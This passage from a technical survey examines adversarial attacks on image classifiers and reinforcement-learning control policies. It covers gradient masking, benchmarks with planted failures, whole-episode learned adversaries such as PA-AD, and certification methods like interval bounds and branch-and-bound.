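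The transfer result is therefore the study's clearest evidence of masking, but it doesn't hold for every network. The next table gives the RL-trained network's accuracy in each transfer experiment, all with the ℓ2 budget of 7.0.

| Dataset and network | Own gradients | Supervised twin's gradients |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, four-layer | 35.21% | 7.25% |
| CIFAR10, six-layer | 48.84% | 8.29% |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-18 | 75.44% | 66.93% |
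| CIFAR10, ResNet-18, pretrained | 65.07% | 67.68% |
| CIFAR100, four-layer | 10.48% | 5.37% |
| CIFAR100, six-layer | 8.04% | 1.82% |
| CIFAR100, ResNet-18 | 32.15% | 51.47% |
| CIFAR100, ResNet-18, pretrained | 45.91% | 47.20% |

Transferred attacks do more damage than direct PGD on all four small networks, but on only one of the four ResNet-18s, which have a deeper standard architecture. This is weak evidence that the larger networks are free of masking, because their twins may have been bad surrogates. If PGD fails on the surrogate, the resulting attack has little effect to transfer. The ordinary supervised ResNet-18 kept 46.08% accuracy on CIFAR10 under PGD, while its hardened version kept only 28.47%. Hardening should raise robustness, so PGD was probably failing on the ordinary network too.

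The cause of the unstable gradients is also uncertain. Zou and colleagues attribute them to the randomness of exploration, but the RL networks trained for 2,000 epochs and the supervised ones for 100, so the longer training may be responsible instead. Training a supervised network for 2,000 epochs would help separate the two explanations.

### Evidence from control policies

These networks classify one image at a time, and unlike a controller's actions, their decisions don't affect the next input. Control policies often learn from policy gradients and random exploration, so they might develop similar gradients, but no equally direct test on a controller seems to have appeared by late 2026.

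Many evaluations may avoid this particular kind of masking because of the norm they use. Attacks on policies mostly use an ℓ∞ limit, under which Zou and colleagues found a gap of no more than four points between RL-trained and supervised networks. The library that Mohan and colleagues built is more of a concern for policies with continuous actions, because it attacks them under an ℓ2 limit. Its three attacks all use gradients: FGSM, PGD, and a saliency attack that changes the two most influential coordinates at each iteration. A policy with masked gradients could do well against all three, so agreement between them would be poor evidence of robustness.

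FGSM did more damage than PGD to their DQN policy on LunarLander, which looks like a known warning sign of gradient masking. On a classifier, this result would suggest that the gradients mislead PGD after the first step. Here the score measures the return, so masking is only one possible explanation.

A transfer test would be more direct, and methods for it exist. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes attacks that train a copy to imitate the policy and then compute perturbations on the copy. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker learns a surrogate policy and a model of the safety constraints from recordings of safe behaviour, which may even come from a different controller. At each time step, the attacker uses the surrogate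 to search for a perturbation within an ℓ∞ limit and passes the result to the real policy.

Attacks that compute perturbations on a copy of the policy are designed for attackers without access to the original, but a tester with full access can use them to check PGD. If perturbations from the copy change the policy's action where PGD failed to at the same budget, PGD has missed a failure. If they do less damage than PGD, the tester has learned little, because the copy may be a poor imitation.

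### Networks with planted failures

With an ordinary network, nobody knows how many failures an attack has missed. To avoid this problem, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained the networks in *SoundnessBench* to fail at inputs chosen in advance. They wanted to test verifiers, the programs that try to prove properties of neural networks. If a verifier reports that it has proved a network robust around an input with a planted failure, the verifier must contain a bug.

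The networks are small, with 10, 25 or 75 inputs, and each input lies between −1 and 1. The perturbation budget is 0.2 or 0.5 per coordinate. For ten of the twenty examples given to each network, Zhou and colleagues picked a random point near a corner of the perturbation set and assigned it the wrong label. Training then pursued two conflicting goals:

- The network should give the wrong label at the planted point. The loss stops pushing once the wrong label leads by 0.01, because a larger lead would create a slope for PGD to follow.
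- The network should give the correct label everywhere else that PGD looks. PGD ran with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps, and the network trained on the perturbations from the last 300 passes through the data, so that it couldn't fix new failures by bringing back old ones.

Zhou and colleagues needed both devices to hide the failures. When they trained on only the latest perturbations, as in ordinary adversarial training, no planted failure stayed hidden in any of the four settings they tried. When they left out the cap on the wrong label's lead, an average of at most 1.2 out of ten stayed hidden.

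After training, all 260 planted points in the 26 networks produced the wrong label. Zhou and colleagues then searched for failures around each example with AutoAttack and with PGD, this time giving PGD 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This allowed up to five million gradient steps per example, compared with ten in a typical attack on a policy at one time step. The attacks still found no failure around 206 of the 260 examples (79%).

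These networks were trained specifically to defeat PGD, so the result doesn't estimate how often PGD misses failures in ordinary networks. The planted failures are also extremely narrow. In two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues measured the distance from each planted point to the nearest input with a correct label. The average was 0.00026 in the network with a budget of 0.5 and 0.00073 in the one with a budget of 0.2. Random sensor noise would be unlikely to hit such a point, but an adversary who knew where it was could use it every time.

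The construction does show that a network can pass PGD with a thousand restarts, and a gradient-free search as well, and still fail inside the perturbation set. Of the 40 failures planted in networks with only ten inputs, 31 stayed hidden, and many control policies have more inputs than that. Training a policy against PGD also shares one of the construction's two goals, because it removes the failures that PGD can find. The ablation suggests that this alone doesn't usually leave hidden failures behind, but it tested only four settings of one small architecture.

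#### What the planted failures revealed about verifiers

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per example. Three of them wrongly reported robustness on examples with planted failures. For two of these, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the errors occurred on networks with average-pooling layers, which replace a patch of values by its mean. Both verifiers use a software package that was written as if neighbouring patches never overlap or leave gaps. The developers fixed it after receiving the test cases. The third, the 2023 version of Marabou, reported robustness on 90% of the examples with planted failures for one transformer network and 100% for another. Its developers suspected the interface to an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

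The same version of Marabou had reported every case in a transformer benchmark as verified at the 2023 verification competition. No other entrant could find a counterexample, so the organisers learned only later that the proofs were invalid. A certificate depends on correct software as well as correct mathematics, and an attack's failure to find a counterexample is weak evidence that either is correct.

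SoundnessBench has since become a VNN-COMP benchmark. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance of the benchmark had a counterexample, so any claimed proof indicated a bug. The 2026 version added a residual network, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes only some of the properties as having hidden counterexamples.

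Passing the benchmark doesn't prove a verifier correct, because a subtle error could go undetected. When Zhou and colleagues deliberately made two verifiers shrink their bounds, the first false claim appeared only after the bounds had shrunk by 26% to 50%, depending on the network.

### Checking a PGD result for masking

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of gradient masking, and researchers now often report whether new defences show them. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports this for an image classifier that keeps 43.65% accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

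| Check | Sign of masking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One step against many | One step does more damage | 76.31% after 1 step, 43.65% after 20 |
| Transfer from another network | Transfer does more damage | 59.17% under transfer |
| Unlimited budget | Some inputs survive | 0% accuracy |
| Random sampling | Random points succeed where PGD failed | No success in 100 points per surviving image |
| Larger budgets | Accuracy stays high | 10.70%, 0.49% and 0% at 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 |

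The classifier passes all five checks. The six-layer RL-trained network in the study by Zou and colleagues fails the transfer check and does badly on the last one. As the ℓ2 budget grew from 0.25 to 7.0, its accuracy fell only from 74.98% to 55.77%, while the supervised network's fell from 74.88% to 5.00%. Accuracy that rises with the budget would be an even clearer sign that the attack is failing. A larger budget includes every perturbation allowed by a smaller one, so the true worst-case accuracy cannot rise, and any measured rise must come from the attack. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports such irregular results for one of its networks.

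Adding steps and restarts is the most common check, but people often read too much into a stable result, which can occur even when the attack is stuck where the loss is flat. For example, *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* found only a marginal drop in accuracy between 100 and 1,000 steps and little change with restarts, and took the stability under restarts as a sign that there was no gradient masking.

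Random restarts can also find failures that extra steps miss. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), increasing the attack to 100 steps without restarts lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, which looks like convergence. An outside evaluator then used 100 steps with 1,000 restarts on 1,000 of the test images and measured 52.9%. The standard error for that sample is about 1.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

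Reasonable checks for a control policy would include PGD with many restarts and at least two losses, perturbations from a separately trained policy, and a gradient-free random search. Square Attack relies on image layout, so a random search over joint angles or velocities would have to change random groups of coordinates instead. Every attack needs the same norm and budget, or the comparison goes wrong as it did with AutoAttack above. The tester should keep the most harmful perturbation found by any attack.

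If a check with another attack finds a harmful perturbation that PGD did not, it proves that PGD missed a failure. Passing the check is weaker evidence, because each check also searches only a finite number of points. For example, if harmful observations filled 3% of the perturbation set, 100 random points would all miss them about one time in twenty. Restarts, extra steps and Square Attack did not find the hidden failures in SoundnessBench. Transfer would probably miss them too, because a separately trained network would be unlikely to fail at the same randomly chosen points.

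## Why changing an action is not the same as lowering the return

Even if PGD found the highest loss in the perturbation set at every time step, it could still miss the worst case, because its loss covers one step and the return depends on the whole episode. A slightly wrong action may barely reduce the immediate reward but take the system to a state where the next slightly wrong action is disastrous.

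For example, a robot walks along a raised path, and the discount factor is 0.99. On the path, the policy moves the robot straight ahead, which earns a reward of 1 per step. The adversary can make the robot stop for a step, which earns 0.5, or veer slightly, which earns 0.9 and takes it to the edge. At the edge, the policy steers the robot back onto the path, which earns 0.9. If the adversary suppresses this correction, the robot earns 0.9 once more, falls, and earns nothing from then on.

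| Action forced on the path | Change in the action | Reward now | Return if the attack then stops | Return if the attack continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Stop | Large | 0.5 | 99.5 | 50 |
| Veer | Small | 0.9 | 99.8 | 1.8 |

An attack that maximises the change in the action makes the robot stop at every step, and so does one that minimises the immediate reward. An attack that minimises an exact estimate of the future return has the same effect if the estimate is for a policy that observes the true state from the next step on, because such a policy always recovers from the edge. Each attack optimises its own loss perfectly, but the robot still earns 50. The worst-case return is 1.8, which takes two errors in a row.

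### Three stand-ins for the return

Zhang and colleagues compared three one-step losses on policies with continuous actions. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack needs only the policy. Their PPO policies draw each action from a normal distribution whose mean μ(ŝ) depends on the observation and whose spread does not. MAD maximises the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the action distributions for the true and the perturbed observation. If the action coordinates vary independently, this amounts to maximising

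D(ŝ) = Σⱼ ( μⱼ(ŝ) − μⱼ(s) )² / σⱼ²

where σⱼ is the standard deviation of action coordinate j. The weakness of this loss is that it ignores the effect of the change. Extra torque that steadies a leg counts as much as extra torque that topples it.

There is a proven link between actions and return, but it runs in one direction. Let T be the largest total variation distance that a permitted perturbation can cause in any state, meaning the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst-case return is at most αT below the return without an attack, where

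α = 2 ( 1 + γ/(1−γ)² ) · R_max

and R_max is the largest absolute reward for one step. So if no perturbation can change the actions, none can lower the return. For small changes the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times R_max, but two returns can never differ by more than 200 times R_max, so the bound is uninformative unless T is below about 1%. The converse doesn't hold at all, since a policy may respond to a perturbation with a very different action that is just as good.

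The critic attack, which Pattanaik and colleagues introduced in 2018, tries to measure harm directly. It uses a critic Q(s, a), a learned estimate of the future return after taking action a in state s, and minimises

Q( s, μ(ŝ) )

The first argument of Q is the true state, because the action takes effect there. The original version of the attack followed the gradient of Q(ŝ, μ(ŝ)), which evaluates the action in the state the policy observes. Zhang and colleagues used the true state instead and found that the attack became more successful.

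The critic attack fails if the critic is inaccurate or has masked gradients. PPO also provides no suitable critic, because it learns only V(s), the estimated return from a state. Zhang and colleagues therefore minimised V(ŝ) when they attacked PPO policies. That search finds an observation that resembles a bad state, but such an observation may not trigger a bad action. A walker that is upright but observes itself stumbling may just take a more careful step. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to resist attacks, and the critic attack even raised its average return from 2,101 to 3,156.

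Robust Sarsa, the strongest of the three attacks in most of their tests, fits a new critic to the frozen policy. Zhang and colleagues run the policy, record each state, action and reward together with the next state s′ and action a′, and train the critic to minimise the sum over these records of

[ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]² + λ · max over â near a of [ Q(s, â) − Q(s, a) ]²

The term on the left makes each estimate agree with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The term on the right, weighted by λ, is a smoothing penalty that grows when a slight change in the action makes the critic's estimate jump. Smoothing matters because the records contain only actions that the policy took. The critic's estimates for other actions are guesses, and a search for the lowest estimate tends to find guesses that are too low. The attack then steers the policy towards actions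 that the critic wrongly rates as harmful. To compute the maximum in the penalty, Zhang and colleagues use a guaranteed upper bound instead of a gradient search. They then use the trained critic in the critic attack above.

The table gives the average return of ordinary PPO policies over 50 episodes, with ε applied to rescaled observations. Walker2d is a two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane.

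| Attack | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | Humanoid, ε = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Critic, minimising V(ŝ) | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| MAD | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |
| Robust Sarsa and MAD combined | 734 | 927 | 884 |

On Walker2d, MAD lowered the return by 3% and did no more damage than random noise, while Robust Sarsa lowered it by 80% with the same budget. Zhang and colleagues don't report how far MAD moved the actions, so it's unclear whether the search found only small changes or found large ones that did little harm. MAD nearly matched Robust Sarsa on Humanoid, so its failure on Walker2d would have been hard to predict.

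The choice of loss can also hide the benefit of a defence. Zhang and colleagues trained a second Walker2d policy with SA-PPO, a version of PPO that penalises changes in the action under perturbation. Under the MAD attack, the SA-PPO policy earned a return of 4,756 and the ordinary policy 4,469, so the defence seems to help little. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, the SA-PPO policy earned 2,606 and the ordinary policy 914.

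The attack reduced the ordinary Hopper policy's return to 779 with the smoothing penalty, but only to 2,757 without it. Zhang and colleagues give the Hopper budget as 0.05 in this comparison and 0.075 in the main results. The 779 appears in both places, so one of the budgets is probably a misprint, but if the unsmoothed attack really had the smaller budget, that accounts for part of the gap. The effect of smoothing was proportionally larger for a DDPG policy that balances a pole, which kept a perfect score of 1,000 under the unsmoothed attack and earned 92 under the smoothed one. Smoothing doesn't always strengthen the attack, however, as the ordinary Humanoid policy earned 716 under the unsmoothed attack and 1,036 under the smoothed one.

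Even a perfectly accurate Robust Sarsa critic has the limitation shown in the robot example. Zhang and colleagues fit the critic to episodes without an attack, so it estimates the return of a policy that observes the true state from the next step on. It can find the most damaging single error, but it underestimates the harm from an error that does damage only if another follows.

### Training an adversary on the whole episode

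One remedy is to recompute the critic for the policy under attack. In the robot example, the first attack makes the robot stop on the path and would suppress the correction at the edge. Under that attack, the edge is worth 0.9, veering 1.8 and stopping 50, so an attack based on these values makes the robot veer and reaches the worst case. This is policy iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP, with the adversary as the decision-maker. But it requires a value for every state, and a critic learned only from episodes under the first attack would have no data about the edge, because a robot that keeps stopping never goes there.

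The method applies because, with the policy frozen, the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP. Showing ŝ in state s leads to state s′ with probability

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

This depends only on the current state and on what the adversary shows the policy. If the frozen policy has a memory, the state must include it.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) solved this MDP exactly for the agent on a grid. For simulated robots they used reinforcement learning:

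1. The adversary, a neural network, receives the true state s and outputs a perturbation Δ.
2. The program clips s + Δ to the perturbation set and passes the result to the frozen policy.
3. The policy acts, and the simulator returns a reward r and the next state.
4. The adversary receives −r, and PPO updates its weights after each batch of steps.

The adversary never uses the attacked policy's gradients, so gradient masking in that policy's network cannot mislead it. Because its reward accumulates over the episode, the adversary can also learn to give up a little reward now to cause a fall later.

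Zhang and colleagues compared the learned adversary with five other attacks, of which Robust Sarsa was usually the strongest. The budget ε is 0.15 for Ant (a four-legged robot) and HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), 0.075 for Hopper, and 0.05 for Walker2d. Each figure is again an average over 50 episodes.

| Policy | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
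| Walker2d, PPO | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant, PPO | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 |

The learned adversary produced negative returns because it made the ordinary Ant and HalfCheetah policies run backwards. Robust Sarsa made them stop moving, which left a small positive return.

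Some policies that had looked fairly robust under other attacks did badly against the learned adversary. A HalfCheetah policy with an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier observations, had a return of 5,609 without an attack. Its return was at least 2,899, about half of that, under random noise, the critic attack, MAD, a transfer attack and Robust Sarsa, but fell to −886 under the learned adversary.

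The learned adversary can also reverse the ranking of two policies. Zhang and colleagues trained a Hopper policy on observations perturbed by the critic attack. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, its return was 1,219, compared with 794 for the ordinary policy, which suggests that the training helped. But under the learned adversary its return was only 291, below the ordinary policy's 636. A tester who used only Robust Sarsa would therefore have picked the policy that does worse against the learned adversary.

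### Training a policy against the adversary

The grid example also suggests a defence. An agent facing a fixed adversary can't observe its state reliably, so it does better if it remembers where it has been. Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a solver for partially observed problems to obtain a controller with eight internal states, which earned nearly the full reward despite the adversary. Such solvers can't handle simulated robots, so the researchers used an LSTM policy for those.

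Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) alternately updates the policy against the current adversary and the adversary against the current policy. Each trained policy was scored by its lowest return under any of six attacks. The best version combines ATLA, an LSTM and SA-PPO's penalty on action changes. It scored 3,765 on Ant, compared with 2,511 for SA-PPO, and 4,806 on HalfCheetah, compared with 3,028. ATLA without the LSTM or the penalty scored only 33 on Ant, so training against a learned adversary alone was not enough there.

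Training a policy against strong adversaries can greatly reduce its return when there is no attack. Li, Lv and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots, and found that policies trained for the worst case had returns 32% to 72% lower without an attack than policies trained the standard way. On HalfCheetah, the return without an attack fell from 5,048 to 1,412, although the lowest return under six attacks rose from −213 to 1,079. The researchers argue that the strongest adversaries create many points where training stalls at a robust but mediocre policy, and they propose varying the adversary's strength during training to avoid these points.

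### A long-term plan with a one-step search inside it

The adversary of Zhang and colleagues has to output a perturbation with as many values as the observation. This works for a robot with 11 or 17 sensor readings but not for images. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) trained such an adversary against a DQN policy for Pong, and the policy's score fell only from 21 to 20.

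Sun and colleagues split the task in two. In their attack, PA-AD, a "director" trained by reinforcement learning decides what the policy should be made to do, and an "actor", which does no learning, searches B(s) for an observation that brings this about. If the policy always takes its highest-scoring action, the director names a target action â and the actor maximises

π(â | ŝ) − max over a ≠ â of π(a | ŝ)

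This is the margin loss with a chosen target. For continuous actions, the actor minimises the distance between μ(ŝ) and â. For a stochastic policy, the director chooses a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as the budget allows.

An adversary loses nothing by planning in terms of actions, because the environment responds only to the action. Two observations that produce the same action probabilities are equally harmful. The adversary also loses nothing by shifting those probabilities as far as possible in its chosen direction. For fixed values of the next states, the expected future return is the average of the action values, weighted by the action probabilities. If shifting the probabilities in some direction lowers this average, shifting them further in the same direction lowers it more. Sun and colleagues use this idea to prove that a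 perfect director with a perfect actor is a worst-case adversary.

Splitting the attack this way makes the learning problem much smaller. On an Atari game, the director chooses among at most 18 actions instead of among images. In the robot example, it would have to learn to choose a veer and then no correction. Finding the observation that causes each action is a search within a single time step, which is the kind of problem PGD was designed for.

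When each pixel could change by at most 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, PA-AD lowered the Pong score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible. Under the same limit, a one-step attack that makes the best action less likely lowered it to −10. On the driving game RoadRunner, PA-AD reduced the score from 46,278 to 0, while the strongest other attack reduced it to 5,765. These scores are averages over 1,000 episodes. The Pong limit is about a twentieth of one brightness level, so storing the perturbed frame as ordinary 8-bit pixels would round the perturbation away. The attack therefore requires access to the network's input in decimal form.

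PA-AD also lowered the returns of policies that earlier work had presented as robust. The next table compares the return under PA-AD with the lowest return under the earlier attacks that Sun and colleagues ran. "ATLA" is the version with an LSTM and the penalty.

| Task | SA-PPO, earlier attacks | SA-PPO, PA-AD | ATLA, earlier attacks | ATLA, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 | 856 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
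| Walker2d | 2,908 | 1,042 | 3,239 | 1,224 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 | 2,512 | 4,806 | 2,576 |
| Ant | 2,511 | −1,296 | 3,765 | 220 |

For Ant and Walker2d, most of the apparent robustness disappeared. The budgets were the same as before, so the policies had already been this fragile. Sun and colleagues then alternated policy training with PA-AD instead of the direct adversary. The resulting Ant policy had a return of 2,986 under PA-AD, but as with ATLA, a stronger attack could lower that figure.

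PA-AD and the one-step attack on Pong had the same budget and full access to the network, and differed mainly in their target. This is good evidence that gradient search can be a strong part of an attack on the return when another part plans ahead.

### One-step attacks since 2025

Newer PGD attacks have continued to change the loss. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, object to versions of PGD that draw one action at random and push the policy away from it, because the gradient then depends on the draw. Their attack, DAPGD, uses all of the action probabilities and maximises the Bhattacharyya distance, which grows as two distributions overlap less:

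J(ŝ) = −ln ∫ √( π(a | ŝ) π(a | s) ) da

The tests used three tasks in which a simulated car navigates around hazards, with ε = 0.1 and 1,000 episodes per reported figure. On a task that rewards driving in a circle, the average return was 42.1 without an attack, 41.4 under 50-step PGD and 33.4 under 50-step DAPGD. TPGD, a version of PGD that maximises a KL divergence, lowered the return almost as much, to 33.9.

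A small gap between DAPGD and TPGD is expected if the spread of the policy's actions doesn't depend on the observation. For two normal distributions with the same spread, the Bhattacharyya distance is D/8 and the KL divergence is D/2, where D is the MAD loss above. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant doesn't change the sign of its gradient, so PGD takes the same steps on all three losses. DAPGD is then MAD with a slightly different starting point. Duan and colleagues report that the Bhattacharyya distance did better than the KL divergence on another task, so either the spread did vary with the observation or the difference is noise.

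DAPGD also lowered the return of policies trained against PGD more than PGD did. On a task in which the car presses buttons, such a policy earned 9.3 under 50-step PGD and 7.5 under DAPGD. But the comparison includes only attacks that optimize each time step separately, so it doesn't show how far a learned adversary could have lowered the return of any of these policies.

A policy with a memory makes one-step attacks weaker still. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, attacked DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and acts on an internal state built up from many frames. They argue that this state dilutes perturbations that change from frame to frame, so an attack has to push in a consistent direction over time. CIVA does this in four steps:

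1. It runs PGD on the frames of a recorded episode to lower the critic's estimate of the return.
2. It extracts the 32 patterns that best account for the resulting perturbations, each of which has 12,288 numbers.
3. During the attack, it runs PGD on the weights of these 32 patterns instead of on the pixels.
4. It averages the weights over time so that the perturbation changes slowly.

On a simulated walking task, DreamerV3 earned a return of 952 without an attack. With a large budget of 24/255 per colour value, CIVA lowered this by 26.07% and MAD by 1.84%. Wang and colleagues also ran an older attack, UAP-RL, which adds the same pattern to every frame. It lowered the return by 23.25%, so a persistent perturbation accounts for most of CIVA's effect.

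On their scale for the shift in the action distribution, MAD scored 0.753 and UAP-RL scored 1.000. MAD changed the actions about three-quarters as much as UAP-RL but caused less than a tenth of the drop in return.

CIVA has the same mismatch as the PPO version of the critic attack. It lowers the critic's estimate for the state that the agent infers from the perturbed frame, which makes the agent's situation look worse but doesn't necessarily make its actions worse. Wang and colleagues describe the effect on actions as indirect. The 26% drop may therefore reflect the choice of loss as much as DreamerV3's robustness.

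### When the adversary's own training fails

Learning to attack is a reinforcement-learning problem, and training can fail in the usual ways. The proof that PA-AD is optimal applies to the best possible director and actor, which training may not find. The actor solves a non-convex problem by approximate search, so it can miss observations, as any PGD attack can. The director can also learn a mediocre plan. In the robot example, an adversary that hasn't yet learned to suppress the correction does worse by making the robot veer than by making it stop, so it may learn to stop the robot and never discover how to make it fall.

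If training always found the worst adversary, no other attack could lower the return further. Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested 28 combinations of task and training method and trained 100 to 200 adversaries against each selected policy, with different settings. In five of the 28 cases, the Robust Sarsa attack produced a lower return than the best learned adversary. For example, an LSTM policy for Walker2d had a return of 1,259 under Robust Sarsa and 1,523 under the learned adversary. That gap is only about 1.5 standard errors, so chance may explain it.

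Later results are less likely to be due to chance. Li, Lv and colleagues ran six attacks on their own policies, and the table shows the three that did best overall. "Direct" is the adversary of Zhang and colleagues, and "robust" means trained for the worst case.

| Policy | Robust Sarsa | Direct adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d, ordinary | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
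| HalfCheetah, ordinary | 1,049 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant, ordinary | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |
| Hopper, robust | 1,001 | 1,032 | 1,799 |
| Walker2d, robust | 1,360 | 1,270 | 1,460 |

No attack is always the strongest. PA-AD did by far the most damage on the ordinary Ant policy. On the ordinary Hopper policy, however, it left a return of 823, while the direct adversary reduced the return to 79. A tester who had run only PA-AD would have overstated the Hopper policy's worst-case return by at least 744, despite PA-AD's proof of optimality.

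A policy may also become robust mainly to the kind of adversary it trained against. The Hopper policy that Sun and colleagues trained against PA-AD earned 2,521 under PA-AD but 1,529 under the direct adversary, which has no access to the policy's gradients. So a tester should include attacks not used in training and report the lowest return under any attack.

Taking the lowest of many averages introduces a small error in the other direction. For the LSTM policy on Walker2d, the return under the learned adversary had a standard deviation of 869, so an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 123. If the tester averaged 50 episodes for each of 100 equally strong adversaries, the lowest average would typically be about 300 below their true mean. The reported figure could then be lower than the worst-case return. To avoid this, the tester can choose the adversary on one set of episodes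 and measure the return on another.

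## Proving that a perturbation cannot change an action

A certificate has to cover every permitted observation, unlike an attack, even one that plans over a whole episode. The simplest useful certificate proves that the policy takes a particular action in a single state, whatever the adversary shows. If the policy always takes its highest-scoring action, it is enough to show that the margin loss is below zero everywhere in B(s).

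The methods in this section compute an upper bound on that loss over the whole set, whereas PGD gives only a lower bound on its maximum. If the upper bound is below zero, no perturbation in the set can change the action.

### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic runs the network on ranges instead of single values. To get the highest possible input to a unit, it takes the top of the range wherever the weight is positive and the bottom wherever the weight is negative. The lowest possible input comes from the opposite choices. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the two ends gives the new range.

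Take the network on which PGD can end at the wrong peak,

L(x) = −1 + 0.5·ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(−x − 0.6)

with x anywhere in [−1, 1]. The calculation has three steps:

1. The input to the left-hand ReLU lies in [−1, 1], and the input to the other in [−1.6, 0.4].
2. After ReLU, the ranges are [0, 1] and [0, 0.4].
3. The loss is therefore at most −1 + 0.5·1 + 4·0.4 = 1.1.

The true maximum is 0.6, at x = −1. The bound is too high because interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs' shared input as independent, using one's value at x = 1 and the other's at x = −1. It does not certify the action here, which is correct because the action changes for x below −0.85.

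If we reduce the weight 4 to 1, the same calculation gives −1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1. This certifies the action for every x in [−1, 1], which PGD could not do with any number of restarts.

Computing interval bounds takes about twice as much computation as running the network, according to Zhang and colleagues. But the ranges can grow at every layer, because the width of a unit's range is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the size of its weight. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an Atari network whose units have 64, 512, 576, 3,136 and 512 inputs in successive layers. Suppose the weights average 0.02 in size and no ReLU cuts off any part of a range. The widths then grow by a factor of about 97,000, and a pixel range of 2/255 becomes a range of about 760 in the score of an action. The ranges grow less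 in real networks, because many of their ReLUs output zero, but this kind of growth can still make the bounds useless.

### Linear relaxation

A linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the observation. The weighted sums in a network are already linear, so only the ReLUs cause difficulty. Suppose the input z to a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. On that range the graph of ReLU is a bent line, and the relaxation replaces it by the triangle that encloses it:

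ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z, ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The triangle contains every input-output pair that the real unit can produce, along with some that it can't. Maximising over this larger set gives a value at least as high as the true maximum, so the result is a valid upper bound. The triangle is also convex, which makes the maximum easy to compute.

In the example, the upper edges are ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5(x + 1) and ReLU(−x − 0.6) ≤ 0.2(1 − x). Substituting both into the loss gives

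L(x) ≤ −1 + 0.25(x + 1) + 0.8(1 − x) = 0.05 − 0.55x

On [−1, 1], the right-hand side reaches its maximum of 0.6 at x = −1. This maximum is exact, and a tester can run the network at x = −1 to produce the failure that PGD can miss.

For a deeper network, the method substitutes such lines layer by layer until only a linear function of the observation remains. If that function is b + c₁ŝ₁ + … + c_dŝ_d, its maximum over the usual perturbation set is

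b + c₁s₁ + … + c_ds_d + ε(|c₁| + … + |c_d|)

The last term has the same form as PGD's predicted gain from one step. PGD's tangent plane matches the loss near one point and may be wrong elsewhere, while this plane lies on or above the loss throughout the set.

The relaxation was exact in the example because both ReLUs have positive weights and the upper edges touch the true graph at both ends of the range. It is usually looser. Take a different loss on the same interval,

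M(x) = −0.6 + ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

which rises to a peak of −0.1 at x = 0.5 and then falls. The action never changes. But the negative weight means that the upper bound depends on the lower edges of one triangle, and the best bound the triangles allow is 0.15. The relaxation fails to certify a safe action.

### Branch-and-bound

Looseness shrinks when the region does, so a verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately. This is branch-and-bound:

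1. Compute an upper bound on the loss over the region. If it is below zero, discard the region.
2. Otherwise, run the real network at some points in the region, such as the point where the bound is highest or one that PGD has found. If the loss is positive at any of them, stop, because the action can change.
3. Otherwise, split the region and repeat for each part.

Splitting the input interval [−1, 1] at 0 makes even the interval bound exact for the original loss L. On [−1, 0], the ReLU with weight 0.5 outputs zero, so the bound is −1 + 4·0.4 = 0.6. On [0, 1], the other ReLU outputs zero, and the bound is −0.5. The larger bound, 0.6, is the true maximum of L.

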